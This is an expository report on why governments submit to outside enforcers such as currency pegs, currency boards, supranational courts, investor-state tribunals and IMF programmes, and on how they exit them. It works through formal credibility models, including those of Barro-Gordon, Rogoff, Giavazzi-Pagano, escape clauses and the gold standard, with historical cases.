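# Binding a nation to outside enforcers, and how nations get out

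## Outside enforcers, the reasons for submitting to them, and the ways out

Governments promise to keep prices stable, treat foreign owners fairly and apply treaties. Since a government can usually change its own laws, others may doubt such promises, and some governments respond by handing part of their authority to an outsider. Bulgaria did this in 1997, after a hyperinflation, when it fixed its currency, the lev, to the German mark by law and let the central bank issue levs only against foreign reserves. In *From Hyperinflation to the Euro*, Enoch and Gulde (2025) include among the lessons of the case the importance of a legal footing, steady application by successive governments and public understanding, and they add that some similar arrangements elsewhere have failed. In a separate paper, they credit the hard limits on money creation, together with the political consensus that the crisis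 produced, with restoring credibility and helping to attract investment. The link passed from the mark to the euro in 1999, and Bulgaria gave up the lev at the start of 2026, after 145 years (Central Banking, *Bulgarian lessons from entering the eurozone*, 2026).

In this report, an outside enforcer is a person, institution or rule that a government does not directly control but to which it has given power over its own conduct. In return, the government hopes to gain credibility, the degree to which others expect it to keep a promise. Nobody can observe credibility directly, so economists often infer it from inflation expectations or from the interest-rate spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark such as US or German government bonds.

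Six kinds of enforcer recur in this report, and three of them concern money. A peg is a government's promise to hold its currency at a fixed rate against another. A currency board, which Bulgaria chose, is a peg fixed by law that allows new local money to be issued only if foreign reserves back it. Dollarization replaces the national currency with a foreign one, usually the US dollar. The fourth kind is a supranational court, such as the Court of Justice of the European Union. The fifth is an investor-state tribunal, where a foreign investor can sue a government outside that government's own courts. The sixth is a programme of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and attaches policy requirements, known as conditionality, to the loan. ICSID, in the table below, is the World Bank centre that administers most investor-state arbitration under a 1965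 convention.

| Kind | Who enforces | What the government gives up | Formal way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | Currency traders and holders of local money, who can sell it for the central bank's reserves | Devaluation and, where money crosses borders freely, most control over interest rates | A decision to change the rate or let it float |
| Currency board | A domestic law, and the foreign central bank behind the anchor currency | The above, plus printing money to fund the budget or rescue banks | Repeal or amendment of the law |
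| Dollarization | The foreign central bank that issues the money | The national currency and the income from issuing it | A new currency law, with rules for converting deposits, wages and debts |
| Supranational court | The court's judges, and the national courts that apply its rulings | The last word on what the treaty requires | Withdrawal from the treaty; in the EU, notice under Article 50, with departure after two years unless the parties agree on another date |
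| Investor-state tribunal | Arbitrators, and courts in other countries that can seize state assets | The power to keep foreign investors' claims in its own courts | Written notice to leave the ICSID convention, effective after six months; investment treaties have separate terms |
| IMF programme | The IMF's Executive Board, which releases the loan in instalments | Part of its discretion over budgets, credit and reform while the programme runs | Cancelling the programme or letting it lapse; the debt remains |

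The last column is a poor guide to how hard it is to leave. What a government loses by abandoning a commitment, including money, reputation and office, depends far more on what has grown up around the commitment than on the legal steps for leaving. A dollarized country could in principle pass a new currency law quickly, but it would then have to persuade its people to accept the new money. A member state that objects to one ruling of the EU court cannot leave only the court; it has to leave the Union, including the single market. The dollarized countries are also an unusual group. According to the Bundesbank's *Global exchange rate arrangements and monetary policy framework* (2026), fourteen countries had no separate legal tender in April 2023. Seven used the US dollar, among them Ecuador, El Salvador and Panama, and most of the fourteen were very small.

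### Whom a commitment persuades, and whom it binds

The usual explanation is that nations submit to outside enforcers to make their promises believable to foreigners and markets. In *Locking in Democracy*, a study of why constitutions let in international law, Ginsburg argues that a promise made now has value only if people believe the government will keep it later, and the government itself may not know what will tempt it by then. One version of this problem is what economists call time inconsistency, in which the policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on it. A government may sincerely invite a foreign company to build a power station, then find it convenient to hold down the price of electricity once the station is built. Ginsburg thinks the problem is worst in new democracies, which have little record to point to, and he reports that they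 tend to be more open to customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of the general practice of states.

Domestic institutions can supply some of the same reassurance. Kiesow Cortez's *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* retells the economic historians North and Weingast's account of England after 1688, in which a stronger Parliament and more independent judges reduced the danger that a state strong enough to protect property would also take it. Kiesow Cortez's own hypothesis, left for later testing, is that the number of veto players, the actors whose consent a change of policy requires, affects how much a government gains from international agreements. Where power is spread among many actors, policy is harder to reverse and others trust it more.

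According to a second group of explanations, ministers who expect to lose office may want to make their reforms hard for the next government to undo. An outside enforcer can do this better than a domestic agency because, Ginsburg argues, international law can put a policy beyond the control of any domestic actor. Those who would have chosen a different policy feel the constraint most. In Bulgaria, the Vazrazhdane party tried to force a national referendum on keeping the lev as the only official currency until 2043, but the Constitutional Court conclusively dismissed the initiative in February 2024, according to *Bulgaria in the Eurozone*, a timeline by the news agency BTA.

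A related but less flattering motive is to beat current opponents. The political theorist Jon Elster had made Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive, the standard image of rational self-binding. Two decades later, in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) recalled that the historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks Seip overstated the point, but now prefers it to his own earlier view of a constitution as chiefly an act of self-restraint. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by stopping his rowers' ears with wax. Kiesow Cortez lists related uses of outside authority. A politician can cite an agreement to refuse favours to a narrow but demanding group of voters, or can blame an unpopular measure on whoever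 now makes the decision.

One act can serve all these purposes, and the participants have little reason to be candid about the mixture. But the purpose affects what later threatens the commitment. A finance minister who binds himself may later be tempted to break the commitment, but if he is binding the opposition, the danger is that they win an election, since they never agreed to the constraint and may regard removing it as a recovery of democratic control.

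### How a loss of freedom can be worth having

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the general idea its modern form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that weakness is often strength because the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the true figure and can hold out for more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable and public bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. Any price above $16,000 now leaves him worse off than walking away, so the seller must accept $16,000 or keep the house.

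Schelling saw a flaw in the device that applies to almost every enforcer in the table. The seller can go to the third party, point out that a sale at $16,000 would bring that party nothing, and offer a modest sum for cancelling the bet. The bet only moves the negotiation to someone who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less inclined to concede. Schelling's remedies were to bet with so many people that nobody could gather them all, or to use an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. The IMF is a weaker third party than the theory assumes if it would rather lend again than record a failure, and so is an investor who has won an award but would settle for half.

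Ulysses faces the same difficulty. Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008) points out that before he binds himself to the mast, he has to bind himself to reward disobedience, because the crew must expect no punishment for ignoring his order to untie him. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza's political parallel, that kings tell their judges to apply the law even against the king. A government that can dismiss or frighten the judge is not bound by him. The law article *Parchment and Politics* raises the problem for constitutions in general. It asks what takes the place of the ropes when a whole political community binds itself, and why a popular president would respect limits that stand in the way of what he wants.

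Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) separates people's reasons for restricting themselves (passion, changes of preference, time inconsistency) from the means they use: removing an option, penalizing it, delaying it, or keeping themselves ignorant of it. States can rarely remove an option for good, and most of the arrangements in the table rely on penalties and delay.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs, a distinction that determines how to read much of the later evidence. A leader ties his hands by arranging a penalty that he suffers only if he later breaks his word, such as punishment by voters. He sinks costs by spending something up front, for instance by mobilizing troops, that he can't recover whatever he does afterwards. Suppose a government gains k from keeping a promise and a larger amount b from breaking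 it. A penalty c for breaking the promise reduces the gain from doing so to b − c, so the government keeps its word if c exceeds b − k. An up-front cost s reduces both gains equally, to k − s and b − s, so the temptation to break the promise is unchanged. Sinking a cost can still persuade others that a government intends to keep its word, because one that intends to break it may not gain enough from being believed to justify spending s.

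In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to institutions, which can create commitments or serve as costly signals. Many outside commitments plausibly do some of both. The austerity a country endures to qualify for the euro is a sunk cost by the time it joins, and the upheaval it would suffer if it left ties its hands.

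Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Cold War crises, argues, however, that states avoid tying their hands over war and peace because being dragged into the wrong war is too dangerous. They prefer sinking costs, and when they do bind themselves, they do it as loosely as they can. He limits the claim to commitments to fight and expects actors in other areas to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case. By his reasoning, we should expect states to bind themselves more tightly over money and trade, since leaving a currency board can ruin a government but will not annihilate a country.

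### Four ways out

A government that wants its freedom back can formally exit by repealing the law, giving notice under the treaty or cancelling the loan programme. Ginsburg reports that fewer than a fifth of the 295 constitutions in a comparative dataset mentioned leaving treaties, and that the US president can end a treaty alone even if making it required the Senate's consent. He notes that easy exit makes a commitment less risky to enter but also less valuable once made.

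In an open breach, a state formally stays in the arrangement but refuses to do what it requires, as when it ignores a court ruling or leaves an arbitration award unpaid. Governments sometimes combine breach with formal exit, as Argentina did in January 2002, when its Congress repealed the law that had tied the peso to the dollar since 1991 and at the same time overrode dollar-linked terms in contracts with utilities.

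Reinterpretation is a quieter way out. The government, or more often a national court, says that the country remains bound but reads the obligation more narrowly than the enforcer does. Loose drafting makes this easier. Reiter finds flexible wording in every alliance treaty since 1945 and, allowing for that wording, no clear violations, so the number of breaches is a poor measure of how much a treaty constrains a government. An escape clause, by contrast, is a provision, written or understood, that allows a government to suspend a commitment in stated circumstances. The agreement permits its use, although a government that stretches the stated circumstances far enough is reinterpreting.

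The last way out of a commitment is to replace it with a deeper one, as Bulgaria did when it gave up its currency board for the euro. *Bulgaria adopts the euro* (Falagiarda, Gartner and Osterloh, 2025) gives the conversion rate as 1.95583 levs per euro, which is also the rate at which Germany exchanged the mark, so the promise of 1997 passed into the new currency at full value. The euro is much harder to leave than the currency board was, but it restricts Bulgarian banks less. Before the changeover, an analysis on evroto.bg, Bulgaria's official euro website, warned that giving up the board would remove an automatic source of discipline. It predicted that the European Central Bank's reserve requirement of only 1 percent would free a lot of money for lending in a country where mortgage credit had already grown 26 percent in a year.

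### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal models come first because they state exactly what a commitment would have to change to work. Their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions, and Fearon himself treats it as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in his model does not operate in all real crises. Case histories show the sequence of decisions and who wanted what, but an outcome in a single country can be explained in many ways, and Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether a visible tactic was deliberate, intuitive or accidental. Treaties, judgments and awards specify precisely what a state owes but provide much less information about what it then does. Attempts at enforcement, such as fines and asset seizures, fill some of that gap, though they come from disputes that had already gone badly and so leave out governments that complied without fuss.

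Statistics across many countries should correct for the oddities of single cases, but they have their own problems. Kiesow Cortez cites one study in which democracies are more likely to sign preferential trade agreements and another in which they are less likely to comply with an IMF obligation, and attributes such conflicts partly to the lack of an agreed mechanism to test. The underlying problem is selection, since it is hard to tell whether a commitment changed a state's conduct or whether the states that joined would have behaved that way anyway. Sunk costs make this harder. If governments join mainly to show good intentions by accepting those costs, the ones with good intentions will join, their interest-rate spreads will fall, and they will later behave exactly as they would have without the enforcer.

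## Models of why a government gains by importing credibility

Milton Friedman argued for binding governments to fixed rules because officials cannot tell how strongly or how soon their measures will work. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) also recommends rules, but does not rely on that premise. Even a government that understands the economy perfectly and wants only what its citizens want is worse off, because of time inconsistency, if it is free to choose the best policy at each moment.

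Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people believed that the government would never put up dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. A plan made in advance accounts for both the direct effect of tomorrow's policy and its effect today on people who anticipate it. A government that chooses again tomorrow ignores the second effect because it is already in the past. The consistent policy is therefore usually worse than the best plan, even though nobody has been short-sighted.

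The same logic applies to taxes on savings. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote for the pair's Nobel prize, gives the example of a government that can tax wages or capital. Once people have saved, a tax on capital can no longer discourage them from saving, so a government with large enough spending needs takes all of it. Savers foresee this and save nothing, so all the tax falls on wages. Everyone is worse off than if the government could have bound itself to a moderate tax.

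### How a well-meaning government arrives at 4 percent inflation

Kydland and Prescott also applied the idea to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out how the public would form its expectations. A simplified version with numbers keeps the essentials. Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation that people expect when they sign wage contracts, and y for output, measured in percentage points above its normal level. Output rises only when inflation is higher than expected, because prices then outrun wages and firms hire more:

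y = π − πᵉ

The government wants to minimize a loss:

½π² + ½(y − 4)²

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second reflects a wish for output 4 points above normal, and this wish may be reasonable. Barro and Gordon point out that income taxes and unemployment benefits hold employment below the efficient level, so the public would like higher output too.

The government moves after the wage contracts are signed, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Substituting for y and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives π + (π − πᵉ − 4) = 0, or

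π = 2 + πᵉ/2

If people expect zero inflation, the government's best choice is 2 percent. If they expect 2 percent, its best choice is 3, and if they expect 3, its best choice is 3.5. People who understand the government's position will not expect a rate they know it won't choose, so they will expect 4 percent, the only rate that the government would choose when people expect it.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
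|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes a promise of zero, and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The public believes the promise, and the government breaks it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The public expects the government to cheat, and it does | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| The public expects the government to cheat, and it delivers zero anyway | 4 | 0 | −4 | 32 |

The third row shows the outcome without commitment. Output is no higher than in the first row and inflation is 4 points higher, so the freedom to choose doubles the loss. A government in that position can't escape simply by resolving to keep inflation low, since that leads to the recession in the fourth row, which doubles the loss again. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that policymakers who care more about unemployment end up with more inflation and no less unemployment, because the public anticipates their preferences.

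Credibility in this model would be worth 8, the difference between the third row and the first. The obstacle, shown in the second row, is that the government gains by breaking its promise if people believe it.

### Reputation, and a banker who minds inflation more

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) describes a remedy that needs no institution. In its model, people trust the government as long as last period's inflation matched what they expected. After a breach, they expect the worst for one period, then trust it again. With the numbers above, cheating reduces the government's loss from 8 to 4 now but raises it from 8 to 16 in the next period. The government keeps its word if it gives next period's losses at least half the weight of today's. A minister who expects to leave office soon, and so gives next period's losses only 40 percent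 of the weight of today's, cheats because the immediate gain of 4 exceeds the weighted penalty of 3.2.

Reputation is weaker still in Barro and Gordon's own version, where the benefit of surprise inflation is proportional to its size. The penalty for breaking a promise of zero inflation equals the temptation to break it before discounting, but is smaller after discounting. Reputation can therefore support only some inflation rate between zero and the rate under full discretion. How long the public's distrust lasts is also an assumption, and changing it changes the outcome. Reputation is least useful to the governments that need it most, which are new ones with no record and those near the end of their terms.

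Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If this banker gives inflation four times the weight the public does, the same calculation yields inflation of 4 ÷ 4, or 1 percent, and the public's loss falls from 16 to 8.5. The drawback is that such a banker does less to offset shocks. If a shock cuts output by 2 points after wages are set, a banker with the public's preferences lets inflation rise by 1 point, which recovers half the lost output. The conservative banker lets inflation rise by only 0.4 points, which leaves output 1.6 points below normal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarizes Rogoff's result as showing that the right appointment balances credibility against this loss of flexibility. It adds that reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drew extensively on this line of research.

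A finance minister could replace a domestic central banker, but not the head of a foreign central bank. In 1985 *The Economist* argued for bringing sterling into the European Monetary System, saying that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would run British monetary policy better than the City gentlemen whom Conservative governments liked to appoint.

### Giavazzi and Pagano's model of the European Monetary System

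The European Monetary System (EMS), which began in 1979, held its members' currencies within narrow bands around agreed rates. Members could change those rates by joint decision, called a realignment. In *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*, Giavazzi and Pagano (1988) asked why a country with high inflation, such as Italy, would want to belong. It seemed obvious to them that membership would lower the country's inflation, but they wanted to know whether its own policymakers would be better off, given the drawbacks of this discipline.

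The penalty for inflation is lost competitiveness. If Italian wages rise by 5 percent while German prices stand still and the exchange rate is fixed, Italian exporters pay 5 percent more for labour but receive no more lire for what they sell abroad. Under the idealized float that Giavazzi and Pagano compare with the EMS, the lira would fall by 5 percent and offset the exporters' higher labour costs.

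At each moment their policymaker values

hq + c(π − πᵉ) − (a/2)π²

Here q is competitiveness, h the weight on exporters' profits, c the gain from surprise inflation and a the cost of inflation itself. Future payoffs shrink at a discount rate ρ. Under floating, q is beyond the policymaker's influence, and he chooses inflation of c/a, which the public expects. Under the EMS, every point of inflation lowers q and keeps it lower until the next realignment. If realignments come every T years and restore q to its starting level, inflation t years after the last one is

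π = (1/a) [c − (h/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρ(T−t)))]

The term after the minus sign is the penalty, the discounted harm to exporters between now and the next realignment. It is largest just after a realignment, when the damage will last longest, and falls to zero as the next one approaches. Inflation therefore rises between realignments and drops back at each one. To see the size of the effect, suppose a = 1, c = 4, h = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, so that floating produces 4 percent inflation, as before.

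| Years between realignments | Inflation just after one | Average inflation | Inflation just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| No realignments | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |

Frequent realignments remove almost all of the discipline. In this first version of the model, the country always gains by joining, and it gains more when realignments are rarer, even though its exporters suffer. Under floating, the policymaker bore the losses from inflation without any gain in output. The public can see the penalty, so expected inflation falls along with actual inflation.

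Giavazzi and Pagano point out a flaw in their own model. A country that starts each interval between realignments at a fair exchange rate and then loses competitiveness will run trade deficits and eventually exhaust its reserves. For membership to last, its partners would have to grant it a devaluation at each realignment large enough to offset in advance the competitiveness it will lose. The policymaker must have no control over the size of this devaluation, because if he could get a larger one by inflating more, the penalty for inflation would vanish and membership would no longer give him credibility.

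With the bonus in place, gains and losses of competitiveness cancel out, so only the two inflation rates matter. A permanently fixed rate changes inflation from c/a to (c − h/ρ)/a, so the country gains if the second figure is closer to zero, which happens when c exceeds h/(2ρ). In the example h/ρ is 3. A country with c = 4 goes from 4 percent inflation to 1 percent and gains a great deal. One with c = 2 goes from 2 percent inflation to 1 percent deflation and still gains, but one with c = 1 goes from 1 percent inflation to 2 percent deflation and loses. Importing discipline therefore helps countries with a serious inflation problem but can harm those with a slight one.

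Giavazzi and Pagano report that, with realignments, a country always gains if c exceeds h/ρ, gains only if realignments are rare enough when c is between h/2ρ and h/ρ, and always loses if c is below h/2ρ. The last two claims appear to contain an algebraic slip. With c = 2 and yearly realignments, inflation runs between 1.7 and 2 percent and competitiveness averages out, which must be better than steady inflation of 2 percent. The apparent slip does not affect the threshold for a permanent peg.

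Between 1978 and 1986, EMS realignments made up only part of the competitiveness that Denmark and Italy had lost against Germany, leaving them 9 and 11 percent less competitive, respectively. In Giavazzi and Pagano's model, incomplete realignments increase both the penalty for inflation and the gain from membership, but the country can stay in the system only until its reserves run out. As that date approaches, the country has less time left to suffer from lost competitiveness, so its inflation rises. Giavazzi and Pagano must also assume that the country won't leave by surprise before then, on the ground that no government could plausibly leave the system unannounced.

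In a published comment on the paper, David Begg wrote that he thought both repairs contrived. When a household overspends, he argued, economists should include its budget in the decision, not assume it will receive extra income or study it only until the money runs out. Maurice Obstfeld, who also commented in print, noted that the best EMS in the model would have no realignments, because the model contains no shocks that would give a country a good reason for one. He added that the loss of competitiveness fitted Italy and perhaps Ireland, but hardly France, whose franc had gained only 2 to 4 percent in real terms from 1979 to early 1986.

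### Why believe a promise about the exchange rate?

Suppose the government in the first table, unable to persuade anyone that it will deliver zero inflation, promises a fixed exchange rate against a currency whose inflation is zero. Its loss is 8 if it keeps the peg and 4 if it abandons the peg once workers have signed their contracts. These are the same losses as before, so a public that disbelieved the first promise has no reason to believe the second. Obstfeld raised this objection with Giavazzi and Pagano, arguing that an account of this kind has to explain why governments can commit themselves to EMS rules when they cannot commit to other economic rules.

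The most common reply is that a peg is easy to monitor, which helps when people cannot otherwise tell cheating from bad luck. Anyone can look up the exchange rate daily, whereas inflation figures arrive late and a government can blame them on oil prices or a poor harvest. In such cases, visibility makes the penalty for a lost reputation more certain. It does not help in the Barro-Gordon model, where the public already observes inflation perfectly and still expects 4 percent because it doubts the government's incentives. Visibility also does nothing to restrain a minister who will leave office before the penalty comes.

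A better reply is that leaving a peg costs more than missing an inflation target. In the worked example, any exit cost above 4 removes the temptation to leave, provided the public already trusts the peg. Obstfeld agreed that EMS members seemed to see significant costs in dropping out, and suspected that these were the lost benefits of cooperation, but the model contained no such cost. He offered France as a possible example. President Giscard d'Estaing may have wanted a high exit cost in order to constrain later governments, which would make the EMS a case of binding others.

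Giavazzi and Giovannini (1988), in *Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?*, tried to explain why a government would lose by leaving the EMS. They conceded that economists had no accepted explanation of why exchange-rate targets should be more credible than money-supply targets. They proposed that the EMS was part of a larger bargain that included the common market, so a government that gave up its exchange-rate target would also give up the rest of the bargain.

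Farm policy was the most concrete link between exchange rates and membership in the European Economic Community. The Community set a single price for cereals and converted it into each currency at the going rate, so a devaluation raised food prices at home and a revaluation cut farmers' incomes. After the franc was devalued and the mark revalued in 1969, France and Germany suspended the free cereals market and introduced border taxes and subsidies. By 1974 a German exporter of butter to Italy received a subsidy of 28.3 percent of the price. Agriculture took up 90 percent of the Community's budget in the early 1970s, and Giavazzi and Giovannini doubted that the Community would have survived if its farm market had failed. In March 1983, after a run on the franc, French ministers defended spending restraint and higher taxes as necessary to stay in the European Monetary System (EMS), which they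 presented as part of Community membership.

The United States, Europe and Japan shared no such market or institutions, so a government that broke an exchange-rate agreement among them would have lost little beyond the agreement itself. Giavazzi and Giovannini therefore firmly concluded that the system could not be copied elsewhere. Their explanation is too strong in one respect, however. The ties gave governments more to lose by leaving the exchange-rate mechanism, but Italy and Britain left it in the crisis of 1992 and remained in the Community.

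While exchange rates are fixed, higher inflation in partner countries makes the anchor country's imports more expensive, so in Giavazzi and Giovannini's phrase it "exports reputation and imports inflation". They found a motive for Germany in the smaller loss of competitiveness it suffered under the EMS when the dollar fell. When the mark rose 25 percent against the dollar between 1969 and 1973, German industry lost 18.6 percent in overall competitiveness. When it rose 27 percent between 1985 and 1987, with other EMS currencies following more closely, the loss was 9 percent. Germany could thus gain from the EMS while the Bundesbank pursued its own monetary targets, and the other members hoped to borrow this independence.

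### What the models can and cannot establish

Giavazzi and Pagano prove that a government can gain from binding itself even after counting all the disadvantages, and they identify the quantities on which this depends. They do not estimate c or h for any country. The ranking also changes under some other assumptions. Soffritti and Zanetti (2007), in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*, repeated the comparison in a newer kind of model in which prices adjust slowly and monetary policy affects output. The peg did worse than free discretion on a conventional loss function for inflation and output, unless imports made up less than about 35 percent of consumption, but it ranked best on the welfare of the model's typical household. They assumed that the public believed the peg, so their result does not show whether a real government could have persuaded them.

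A model of this sort can show that a gain is possible, but it leaves out the timing and motives needed to tell whether any country received one. Giavazzi and Giovannini's own mixed estimates show the difficulty. Inflation in Ireland, France and Italy fell below its earlier pattern only between 1982 and 1985, years after the EMS began, and Britain, outside the system, followed a similar course. They traced the changes in the three member countries to domestic measures such as the Irish pay freeze and the Italian limit on wage indexation. They concluded that membership might have helped only by giving governments a justification for unpopular policies.

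## Models of commitments with an exit built in

Obstfeld objected that nothing ever happens in Giavazzi and Pagano's model to justify a realignment. Real governments face wars, banking panics and collapsing export prices, and one that has promised never to devalue must hold its exchange rate through all of them. In the worst years, the harm from doing so can far outweigh the benefit of the trust it preserves, so an absolute rule may be worse than a rule with exceptions. But exceptions also have a drawback, because people who know about them allow for a possible devaluation when they sign contracts.

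Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, recommended that the government follow a simple rule that outsiders can verify, but keep some discretion for unusual circumstances. They emphasized that the standard arguments against simple rules then lose their force, presumably because the rule no longer has to suit every situation. A penalty for leaving the rule stops the government from claiming unusual circumstances every year.

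### Setting the price of an exit

Suppose that keeping a rule causes the country a loss of u² when a shock of size u hits, and that leaving the rule replaces this loss with a fixed loss of 9. Shocks are of size 1 with probability 0.9 and size 5 with probability 0.1. The government keeps the rule after a small shock, since the loss is only 1, but leaves after a large one to avoid a loss of 25. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If the government could never leave, it would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. An unbreakable rule is therefore better only if its added credibility is worth more than the difference, 1.6.

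| Exit cost | What the government does | Expected loss, ignoring credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Leaves after every shock | 0.5 |
| 2 | Leaves only after large shocks | 1.1 |
| 9 | Leaves only after large shocks | 1.8 |
| 20 | Leaves only after large shocks | 2.9 |
| 30 | Never leaves | 3.4 |

Low exit costs look best in the table only because it leaves out credibility. An exit cost of 0.5 does not bind the government at all. A cost of 2 is also too low if the government can gain 4 by surprising a trusting public, as it could in the earlier inflation example. If that gain adds to the cost of the shock, the exit cost must be above 5 to keep the government from leaving in small shocks, and below 29 to let it leave in large ones. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) explains that policymakers often stop short of the strongest commitments because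 they would lose more by breaking them.

An exit makes a rule less credible, which does harm even in ordinary years. Suppose that leaving the rule would raise prices by 10 percent, and that people put the chance of this at one in ten each year. They will build 1 percent inflation into every wage contract. In the nine years out of ten when the government keeps the rule, prices stay level, wages are 1 percent too high and output falls a point below normal. An unbreakable rule would prevent these small recessions, so a government choosing between the two has to judge whether the loss from them exceeds 1.6. It must also consider that a known exit may tempt speculators to try to force it out of the rule.

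Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model applies the same idea to a central bank. She starts from Rogoff's conservative banker but lets the government overrule him, which adds a fixed amount to its loss. Suppose that amount is 9 for the banker in the earlier example, and people expect 1 percent inflation. After a shock that cuts output by 2 points, the banker chooses 1.4 percent inflation, while the government would prefer 3.5. With the earlier loss function, the government's gain from overruling him is the square of the gap between these rates, about 4.4, so it leaves him alone. After a shock of 10 points, he would choose 3 percent and the government would prefer 7.5, so it would gain about 20 by overruling him. The banker foresees this and raises inflation to 4.5 percent. The gain is then exactly 9, and the government no longer has a reason to step in.

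The government in this model never overrules the banker, so it never incurs the cost of 9. Someone who counted overrides might conclude that the banker was fully independent, although the threat of an override had moved inflation by 1.5 points. Lohmann found that a government able to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling him does better than one that appoints a banker it can never overrule. This result depends on the cost staying fixed. If the government could lower it after wage contracts are signed, it would regain full discretion, and the public would expect this.

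### What makes an exception believable

Outsiders have to be able to tell an excused exit from ordinary cheating. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, argue that the rule must therefore be simple and transparent, with only a few exceptions. The event that triggers an exception should be one that everybody can observe and that the government cannot fake and did not cause. A major war is easy to observe and very hard to fake, and although governments do start wars, they rarely do so in order to print money. A banking panic is harder to judge, because the central bank's own lending may have caused it. Bordo and Schwartz think that a government invoking a panic, or a fall in its export prices, would arouse more suspicion than one invoking a war.

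The Bretton Woods system, under which most countries after the Second World War pegged their currencies to the dollar, had a much vaguer trigger. A member could change its parity in a "fundamental disequilibrium", but nobody defined the term. Speculators had to guess when a government would invoke the exception, so they sold the currency in advance. Also unlike the older practice, the system did not require a member that used the exception to return to its original parity.

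When nobody can verify whether the conditions for using an exception have been met, the penalty for using it has to discourage abuse. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that agree to lower trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will later press for protection. Either may raise a barrier temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance, then return to the agreement with its reputation intact. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly, and if it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the whole agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the formal escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. An antidumping complaint, which accuses the exporter of unfair trade, required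 no such compensation, and Rosendorff and Milner expect governments to use antidumping measures more often than the escape clause. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments bargain less stubbornly over terms they can later suspend.

### Gold as a promise with a wartime exception

Under the gold standard, a government promised to buy and sell gold and redeem paper money at a fixed price. The United States kept the price at $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933, apart from a long suspension that began in the Civil War. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the leading countries before 1914 treated this promise as a rule with an exception for war. A government at war could stop redeeming its notes and pay for the fighting with paper money and bonds. After the war, it eventually had to return to gold at the old price,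 even if this meant forcing prices down.

Returning to gold at the old price kept wartime suspensions from destroying the rule. Devaluing in every war would have taught people to expect rising prices over the long run, whereas a temporary suspension gave them reason to hold the paper. Suppose an investor paid £100 in notes for a wartime bond when the notes had lost a fifth of their value in gold. If the government later repaid him £100 at the old parity, he received 25 percent more gold than he had lent, apart from interest. Investors who expected this would lend on better terms during the war. Once they had lent, however, the government had an incentive to repay them in cheaper money, which is the time-inconsistency problem again.

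Britain faced this temptation after the wars with France. In February 1797, with an invasion threatening and its gold reserve depleted, the Bank of England got the government's permission to stop redeeming its notes. The official order recommended a return to gold by 24 June that year, but the Bank did not fully resume payments until 1821. Parliament set a timetable in 1819 and kept the old parity, although farming interests and Birmingham manufacturers, hurt by falling prices, pressed for a lower one.

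The rule was vaguest about how long a delay it permitted after a war. Bordo and Kydland's formal version assumes the same delay after every war, but no law fixed its length. Peace came in 1815, and as target dates in 1816 and 1818 approached, the Bank asked for more time. Bordo and Kydland regard these postponements as departures from the rule, while Bordo and Schwartz treat the whole suspension as a proper use of the exception, which they take to include a period of adjustment. If two papers that share an author can differ on this, a bondholder in 1817 could hardly have known whether the government was already breaking its promise.

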